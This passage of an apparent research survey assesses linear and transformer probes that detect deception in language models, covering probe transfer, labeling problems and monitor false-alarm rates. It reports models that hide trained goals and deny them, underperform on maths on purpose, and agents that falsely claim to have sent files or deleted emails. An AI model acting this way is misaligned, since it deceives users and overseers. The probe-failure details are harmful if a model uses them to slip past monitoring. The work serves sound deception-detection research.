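The paper proposes another signature that needs no trained probe. It arranges the activations at one layer as a table with one row per token, and calculates how much of the table's content lies outside its eight strongest directions:

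1 − (*σ*₁ + … + *σ*₈)/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂ + …).

The singular values, the *σ*s, measure the strength of each direction and are listed from largest to smallest. This value was more than twice as high in a GPT-2 model that had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones after a trigger as in one that had learned only wrong answers. Nyoma interprets this as conflict between what the model has learned and what it outputs.

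Prompt length could produce much of the difference. A text of eight tokens has at most eight nonzero singular values, so the measure is zero regardless of what the model computes, and it tends to rise as tokens are added. The GPT-2 experiment did not match prompt lengths, since only the lying prompts contained the trigger. A later experiment with Qwen matched them, and the lies still scored higher on all 20 facts. But it padded the honest prompts by repeating "Note:", and repeated words probably have similar activations, so they would raise the measure less than the varied words of a lying prompt.

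### Half a direction in common

For safety, the most important comparison is between lies a model tells on request and lies it tells without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt contained a true fact and a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous setting, the situation gave the model a reason to deceive, but the prompt didn't tell it to, and another language model judged whether it had deceived.

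During the response, the directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine of 0.011, but this baseline is too low because real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. If they varied mainly along about 100 directions, unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1, which is still well below the observed values.

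We can picture each kind of deception as having a direction made up of a shared part *c* and a specific part *s*:

*d*(instructed) = *c* + *s*₁ and *d*(spontaneous) = *c* + *s*₂.

If all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two directions is 0.5. A probe trained on one kind of deception will then detect the other, but only through the shared part, so lies and honest answers will be half as far apart along the probe's direction.

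How much this lowers a probe's AUROC depends on how far the lies were from honest answers to begin with. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation in every direction. If spontaneous lies are three standard deviations from honest answers, a probe trained on them has an AUROC of 0.98. A probe trained on instructed lies would separate the same two groups by only 1.5 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.86. If instructed lies are nine standard deviations from honest answers, a probe trained on spontaneous lies still separates them by 4.5 and has an AUROC of 0.999.

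The actual results were close to this. Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while the best result in the other direction was 0.918. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may be subtler, so probes trained on it generalize better. That could be true, but in the example a single shared part produces the same asymmetry just because instructed lies are easier to separate from honest answers.

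The shared part didn't show which kind of deception was taking place. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. It classified nearly all the honest answers correctly but missed most of the deception. The simpler probe for deception in general transferred well.

The best place to detect deception also differed from the best place to change it. Directions taken from just before the response began worked best for *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. At that position, a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception even when trained on it, with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding the instructed fabrication direction raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, and adding the spontaneous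 one raised it to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of fabricated answers honest, and subtracting the spontaneous one made 86% honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The 97% and 86% correspond to 28 and 25 of only 29 scenarios.

The instructed and spontaneous directions were almost perpendicular at this earlier position, with cosines of 0.05 or below. Luikham measured these cosines at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, so the steering directions may not have been equally distinct. If they were, a model can start to deceive along two nearly unrelated directions and end up in states that partly resemble each other. That would be evidence for a common signature, but also evidence against a single place where the decision has to be made.

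### Searching for the part that transfers

If an ordinary probe combines parts shared across kinds of deception with parts specific to one kind, removing the specific parts might help it transfer to other kinds. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception and tested them on deliberate underperformance and on two datasets in which a model conceals insider trading.

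They broke the role-play activations into 100 principal components and searched for the subset that gave the best transfer. The probe's weights always came from the role-play data, but the search used labeled examples from the target dataset. The search selected between 8 and 15 components. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on underperformance. The probe already transferred well to the other insider-trading dataset, with an AUROC of 0.874.

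A successful search of this kind is not strong evidence of a shared signature of deception. If role-play and underperformance had nothing in common, about 50 of the 100 components would still have weights that point the right way for the new dataset by luck, and a search with access to the answers could pick out the most useful of them. Yoo and Skapars tested the chosen subset on new examples from the target dataset, but this doesn't rule out luck, because a component that points the right way by luck will usually do so for those examples too.

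Their other method avoids this problem. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each component, described the difference, and rated how likely it was to matter in other settings. The researchers kept the 19 highest-rated components, without using any examples from the targets. The AUROC rose to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset but only to 0.662 on underperformance. The first result suggests that some general features of deception were present and that the original probe gave too much weight to features specific to role-play.

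*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) takes a similar approach but gets its directions from personas. It prompts a model to take on harmful and harmless personas, finds the main directions in which the resulting activations differ, and trains probes only on those directions. These probes transferred better between deception datasets than probes trained on the full activations.

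### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to reconcile these results. It proposes that models represent truthfulness along many directions, some useful for every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the others and on some datasets of strategic deception.

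The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, with AUROCs around 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers recorded the model's answer to a science question, then asked again with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer and compared them with cases in which the same user preferred some answer and the model kept its own. This comparison controls for wording much better than one between a role-play and a quiz, so it is among the best evidence that one kind of lie can have a partly separate signature.

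The probes also failed on a dataset in which a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The researchers count the model's *true* statements there as lies, since the user expects false ones. This failure is less surprising, because a probe that detects false statements should classify the statements in that dataset backwards.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one dataset had failed to find it. This is true if "general" means that one direction separates the examples in every dataset, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses a common representation. Suppose there were ten kinds of lie, each with a direction perpendicular to the others. The sum of those directions would detect all ten, because each kind of lie would raise the score along its own direction, but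 it would fail on an eleventh kind with its own perpendicular direction.

Steering experiments gave this explanation some support. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. Because the test used only factual questions, it favored directions found in factual data.

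There is also evidence that the sharing is partial. When the researchers erased the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes, the new probes still transferred to some kinds but failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased and which kind the probes were trained on. In a mathematical model of these results, most of the information lay in directions shared by three to six of the ten kinds.

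The study reports that a modified cosine between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98. The ordinary cosine reached only 0.56. The formula is

*w*_Aᵀ*Σw*_B / √(*w*_Aᵀ*Σw*_A × *w*_Bᵀ*Σw*_B),

where *Σ* describes how the test activations vary together. Written out, this is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples. If probe B is nearly perfect on its own dataset and probe A gives similar scores there, probe A must do well too. The formula is a useful way to compare directions, but it can't predict whether a probe will work on a kind of lie that nobody has labeled, since it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

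Pandey argues that poor probe transfer between truth and sycophancy doesn't show that they have separate mechanisms, because trained probes overfit to peculiarities of their task. He attributes another study's finding of little overlap to differences in prompt format. When he tested twelve models with identical templates, the overlap between the attention heads for truth and those for sycophancy ranged from 40% to 87%. This is good evidence of shared components, but the same heads can write different vectors into the residual stream on different inputs. Sycophancy and other lies could therefore use many of the same components and still need different probes.

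The results would fit together if lies usually share a common part that is often small compared with the parts specific to each situation. On this account, probes transfer when the specific parts are small or similar, fail when they are much larger than the common part, and give reversed scores when they point in opposite directions. Training on more kinds of deception should help because the specific parts tend to cancel, as *t*_P did when the training data included negated statements. But Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

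The balance between common and specific parts can also change within one model. In the base version of Llama-70B, trained only to predict text, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. After further training as an assistant, the AUROC was 0.62, although nobody designed that training to hide anything from probes. Training can also make a given method of reading activations fail without changing the model's behavior.

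## Whether deception probes read deception or something that accompanies it

To train or test a probe, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that we don't yet have such examples for strategic deception. A model that says something false may be acting on a reflex learned in training, playing a character, or mistaken because the prompt changed what it believes. If these cases make up much of a dataset, a probe can score highly on it by detecting something other than deception.

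### The President's question

MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs, includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro promises that they are. The reply counts as dishonest under MASK's rule because it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

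But the reply also describes the agent's stiff posture and steady voice, as a short story would. Smith and colleagues therefore doubt that Gemini believed it was in this situation, and other evidence supports them. They asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, and all but one model found most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini often guessed that the person behind a MASK prompt was an AI researcher, and it almost always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. None of this is conclusive, because a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until someone asks.

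If Gemini did treat the scene as fiction, it wasn't trying to deceive anyone, because the person reading the reply knows that there is no President in the conversation. A perfect detector of deceptive intent would then not flag the reply, which the benchmark would count as an error, while a detector of spy fiction would flag it and be scored as correct.

In another experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. They think this changed what Gemini believed about itself, because they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of claiming to be Qwen, and a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The claim still seems like a lie, because without the prompt Gemini identifies itself as Gemini.

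Researchers who look for knowing falsehoods instead of deception don't have to judge intent, but they still have to establish what the model believes. It also isn't obvious how to label fiction. An actor's lines could all count as false, even when the character is telling the truth, or as neither true nor false.

### High scores from recognizing the prompt

Researchers often obtain lies by telling a model to lie, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. Suppose 100 prompts tell a model to lie and another 100 tell it to be honest. The model always obeys the instruction to be honest, but it correctly answers 35 of the 100 questions on which it was told to lie. A probe that recognizes only the instruction gives a score of 1 to all 100 responses to the prompts that ask for lies, including the 35 correct ones, and 0 to the rest.

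If the researchers label the responses by their prompts, this probe has an AUROC of 1.0. If they label them by what the model said, there are 65 lies and 135 honest answers. Each lie scores higher than 100 of the honest answers and ties with the other 35. Since ties count as half,

AUROC = (100 + 0.5 × 35)/135 ≈ 0.87.

The probe still scores well, although it contains no information about the answers. Researchers would detect the shortcut only if they compared the 65 lies with just the 35 honest answers given after the same instruction, where the AUROC is 0.5. Kumar's finding that successful and failed lies score alike suggests that some real probes behave much like this one.

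### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

An observer could avoid collecting lies by training a probe to detect the truth while a model is behaving honestly, then later comparing the probe's output with what the model says. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make such a probe score far below chance once the model starts deceiving. A low score therefore does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

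In this single-author study, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and tell a rival the opposite. One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned this from rewards, and after training it gave every rival in the test a false answer.

We can use the square of beliefs and assertions to see what happens to the probe. Let *B* be +1 or −1 depending on the secret bit, and let *A* be +1 or −1 depending on the answer the model should give. A linear probe computes

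*w*_B*B* + *w*_A*A*.

With allies, *A* always equals *B*, so the score is (*w*_B + *w*_A)*B*. Any weights with a positive sum separate the two values of the bit perfectly, so we can't tell from the training data which of the two numbers the probe relies on. With rivals, *A* is always −*B*, so the score becomes (*w*_B − *w*_A)*B*. If the probe relies more on the answer than on the bit, it ranks every rival trial backwards and has an AUROC of 0.

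Probes trained only on Gemma's conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the final layer. The AUROCs for the truth and the expected answer always add up to one, so these "truth probes" predicted the expected answer with an average AUROC of 0.994. At earlier layers, ally-trained probes could rank the rival trials correctly. This would make sense if the answer becomes more prominent as the model gets closer to giving it.

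Jayabahu then trained new probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, so that the truth and the expected answer no longer coincided. On the same rival trials, these probes scored 1.000 from layer 4 to the final layer, so the truth was still linearly readable where it had seemed to disappear with the first probe. In four models trained with rewards, the cosine between the old and new probes ranged from 0.53 to 0.59. The new probes were therefore not just the old ones with the sign reversed, which would have given a cosine of −1.

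A probe might also detect the symbol that the model is about to write. In a simple version of the game, a model that means 1 writes "1", so the main experiments use a new code for every question. The model might be told to write L if the bit is 0 and K if it is 1, then be given other letters or the reverse order next time. If the bit is 1 and the user is a rival, the model should answer 0, which it writes as L under the first code. Changing the code separates an answer's meaning from its symbol. Training on both kinds of user also separates the answer from the truth, because the same answer can be true or false.

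The experiment is clean but narrow. The second set of probes had about twice as much training data, including labeled examples from rivals, so the improvement may not come only from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probes may be detecting a copy that the network carries along. That would show that the information survived, but not that the model believed or used it. When models had to infer the bit instead, none of the trained or instructed ones deceived reliably.

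The study also doesn't show that earlier below-chance results had this cause. It shows that we can't tell from the score alone whether the truth was erased or the probe was following the answer all along. Retraining the probe for each new situation can be just as misleading. For one wording of the system prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained under another wording scored 0.986. Both probes scored perfectly on allies.

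### Training on statements that contradict the conversation

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues report the best evidence that probes can detect false statements without relying on such shortcuts. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labeled by whether the model's last reply is a *contextual falsehood*, meaning it contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on *introspective falsehoods*, such as denials of a hidden goal, where the transcript alone doesn't reveal what the model believes.

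About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation, such as whether the first answer was accurate. This gives four combinations:

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | The reply is |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | true |
| Honest | No | false |
| Deceptive | Yes | false |
| Deceptive | No | true |

This is the same kind of problem as the square. The label depends on how the word "Yes" and an earlier lie fit together, so neither is enough to predict it alone. Linear probes fitted to single layers of the largest Qwen model still averaged an AUROC of 0.925 on held-out transcripts, so the network probably computes much of the mismatch itself, as the two extra neurons did in our earlier example.

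The small transformer probe, the most powerful in the study, scored 0.998 on those transcripts. It reads six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, at every token of the last question and reply. It combines information first across tokens and then across layers.

For most tests of hidden goals, the researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the model's denial. They record the probe's score once with "Yes." as the reply and once with "No.", then subtract one score from the other. If the probe gives a higher score to any conversation about computer hardware, the extra amount appears in both scores and cancels out. A bias that affects "Yes" and "No" differently would remain.

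In the comparison of two models that give the same denial, the probe ranked false denials above true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. It also separated them at a threshold chosen on other data, catching 94% of the false denials and flagging 3% of the true ones. Since the transcripts match, the probe must have used some difference in how the two networks processed them.

### Could the probe be recognizing the model or the topic?

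That difference may not be the lie, since the two models also have different weights. If fine-tuning raised one model's scores for a reason unrelated to lying, the AUROC would be high anyway. Testing hundreds of denials doesn't rule this out, because they all come from the same two models.

Tests within one model are more informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each of eight models about its own hidden behavior and about the other models' hidden behaviors. Each model lied about its own behavior but could honestly deny having the others.

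| Hidden behavior | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of self-report | Lies the probe catches at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs to enterprise customers | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations about AI safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
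| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Answers mathematics questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Within each row, the lies and honest answers come from the same model, so a probe can't separate them by recognizing the model. It might separate them by topic, because the lies concern one hidden behavior and the honest answers concern others. A fixed bias toward one topic would not explain the whole table, because the topic of the lies in one row is a topic of the honest answers in the others. But fine-tuning may make the topic of a model's own hidden behavior stand out in its activations, whether or not the model is lying about it.

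The Bird Labs model is a good test of this because it pursues its hidden goal only with enterprise customers. The system prompts for enterprise and free customers differ by only one line, and the researchers treat the model's denials to free customers as true. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers, so neither the model's weights nor the topic alone can explain the difference.

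But the topic seems to have some effect. Even for free customers, denials about Bird Labs scored higher than honest answers about other topics, with an AUROC of 0.745. The AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models that assume the user's gender are not much higher. Those models make this assumption in every conversation, so there is no honest condition to show how much of their AUROCs comes from the topic.

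The probe might also respond to an active goal rather than to the false denial. One could test this with the Bird Labs model, which learned to reveal its goal when someone gives it a password. If its honest confession to an enterprise customer scored low, the probe would have to be detecting more than the goal.

Another test controls for both model and topic. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then claimed in the prompt that the answer key marked a different letter. Sometimes the model argued for that letter without mentioning the key. The researchers compared these answers with its answers to the same questions when the claimed key agreed with the model. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and larger ones, the transformer probe distinguished the two sets of answers almost perfectly.

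Here the probe could be detecting that the claimed key conflicts with what the model knows, a conflict that exists before the model follows it. The test kept only answers that followed the key, leaving out cases where a model saw the wrong key and rejected it. Those cases would have shown whether the probe detects the conflict or the lie. In a third test, on politically sensitive questions, each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, so it is hard to rule out that the probe was recognizing the topic.

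The self-report column uses the probability that the model gives to "No" rather than "Yes" when asked whether it responded truthfully. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.91, the same as the probe's. Although these models had learned to deny their behavior, they gave "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie than after a truthful response. This supports the view that the lies left a trace, but it also means that finding the trace often didn't require reading the activations.

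### Why earlier probes did worse on the same models

Seven of the eight models come from *Did you lie?*, whose results were much less encouraging. Its best probe was trained on lies about which country a city is in. The model is asked whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the activations at its yes-or-no reply. The median AUROC was 0.87 on lies induced by a prompt, but 0.75 on the models trained to hide something.

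Another probe, trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts, also had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed, was only 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The threshold left most lies and most honest answers on the same side. It is fair to call such a probe ineffective for practical use, but the activations still contained some information about the lies.

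To test whether fine-tuning had caused the drop, the researchers also put the secret about the user's gender into a system prompt, without any fine-tuning. The yes-or-no probe then scored at least 0.90, so the behavior alone did not cause its drop. The likely cause is something that fine-tuning changed. The probe based on pairs of prompts did badly even without fine-tuning, so the kind of lie is probably at least part of the cause there.

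Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median of 0.94 for their method on the seven models, compared with 0.75 for the yes-or-no probe. These transcripts included the models' written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, so the comparison overstates how well their probe detects unspoken deception. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, their method's median over the same seven models was 0.90. Simple linear probes on single layers had medians between 0.74 and 0.86 in the researchers' comparison. So part of the improvement comes from combining layers and tokens, and part may come from the training data or the choice of questions, whose effects the study did not separate.

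The models in *Did you lie?* also partly address the labeling problem. The paper checked whether they used their hidden beliefs in tasks that didn't ask about those beliefs. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" has to show whether the speaker is male or female. The two gender models based on Qwen 3.6 used the gender they had learned in 78% of such cases on average. A model trained only to give a denial would not be expected to do this.

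The mathematics model is harder to interpret. On nearly all held-out mathematics questions, it reasoned about underperforming, which suggests it knew what it was doing. But the probe's AUROC on its denials was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it with no prior context. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they first gave the model a mathematics question and let it answer wrongly.

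This could be because the wrong answer reminded the model of its goal. The test could also have become easier in a different way, because the conversation now contained an answer that contradicted the denial, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. A second tool, which uses a language model to answer questions about activations, also did worst on this model, though its AUROC was higher, at 0.80.

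The reasoning becomes circular if researchers count a detector's failure as evidence that the model wasn't lying, because no result can then count against the detector. *Did you lie?* points out a related problem, that proving what a model believes is already a form of lie detection. Both studies kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so their results may not apply to a model that never writes its goal down.

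### A trace without a place

The transformer probe can't show where in the network a lie is, but the linear probes, each fitted to a single layer, give a little information about this. In every model, each of the six layers had a probe that did better than guessing on the training data. The signal is present across much of the network's depth, though later layers may only be copying what an earlier layer computed. This supports the trace reading, and the success on hidden goals gives some support to the signature reading for false statements. These results don't support the region reading, because nobody removed anything from the models and checked whether they could still lie.

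The way the researchers collected the scores also limits what the scores can show about intent. The researchers themselves wrote "Yes." after the question about truthfulness, and most of the training replies came from other models or from fixed lists. The probe therefore learned to detect what happens inside a model when a false statement appears in its own turn, regardless of who wrote the statement. A model could trigger the probe by recognizing that the statement contradicts what it knows, without having decided to deceive. That may be good enough for an observer who wants to know whether a statement conflicts with the model's knowledge.

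### From an alarm to a lie

A signal can appear in a model that is not deceiving anyone. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, often under pressure. One agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user it had sent the label. Another ran out of permitted queries before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted them all.

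A language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had done and labeled the misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues call this behavioral deception and make no claim about intent. The second agent, for instance, may have confused what it had planned with what it had done. Zhang and colleagues then replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on that model's activations. Such a probe can learn to detect that a report conflicts with the record, but it can't show what happened inside the agent that wrote the report.

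The probes reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of honest cases, they caught only 56.8% of the deceptive ones. The figures differ because AUROC covers every possible threshold, while a monitor with few false alarms can flag only the highest-scoring cases. The earlier table shows a similar gap for the model that promotes itself, with an AUROC of 0.90 but only 17% of its lies caught.

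These rates say how often an alarm occurs when an agent is deceptive or honest. An observer who hears an alarm needs the reverse, the chance that the agent is deceptive. That also depends on how common deception is. Suppose that one turn in 1,000 is deceptive, and treat both rates as if they applied to single turns. This is a simplification, because the probes give one score to a whole run, which averages 16 turns. Out of 100,000 turns, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches about 57 of them. It also raises an alarm on 2% of the 99,900 honest turns, or 1,998. The share of alarms that are right is

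57/(57 + 1,998) ≈ 2.8%.

About 97 of every 100 alarms would therefore be false. Even if the probe caught every deceptive turn, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct at its present detection rate, the probe would have to raise false alarms on about one honest turn in 1,760 instead of one in 50.

Even a 2% false-alarm rate is hard to guarantee on new material. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' answer-key test, the more complex probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers on the two weakest models, at thresholds meant to flag 5%. On most larger models, the transformer probe flagged 7% or less. The share of lies caught can also depend on small implementation details. *Did you lie?* found an error in how the code for a well-known 2025 probe set its threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from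 at least 96% to 73.2%.

A second detector could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With the same rates, about 45% of the turns that triggered both would be deceptive. But if both detectors respond to the same thing that accompanies deception, such as a contradiction in the transcript or a fictional scene, an honest turn that triggers one will usually trigger the other, and the second detector will add little.
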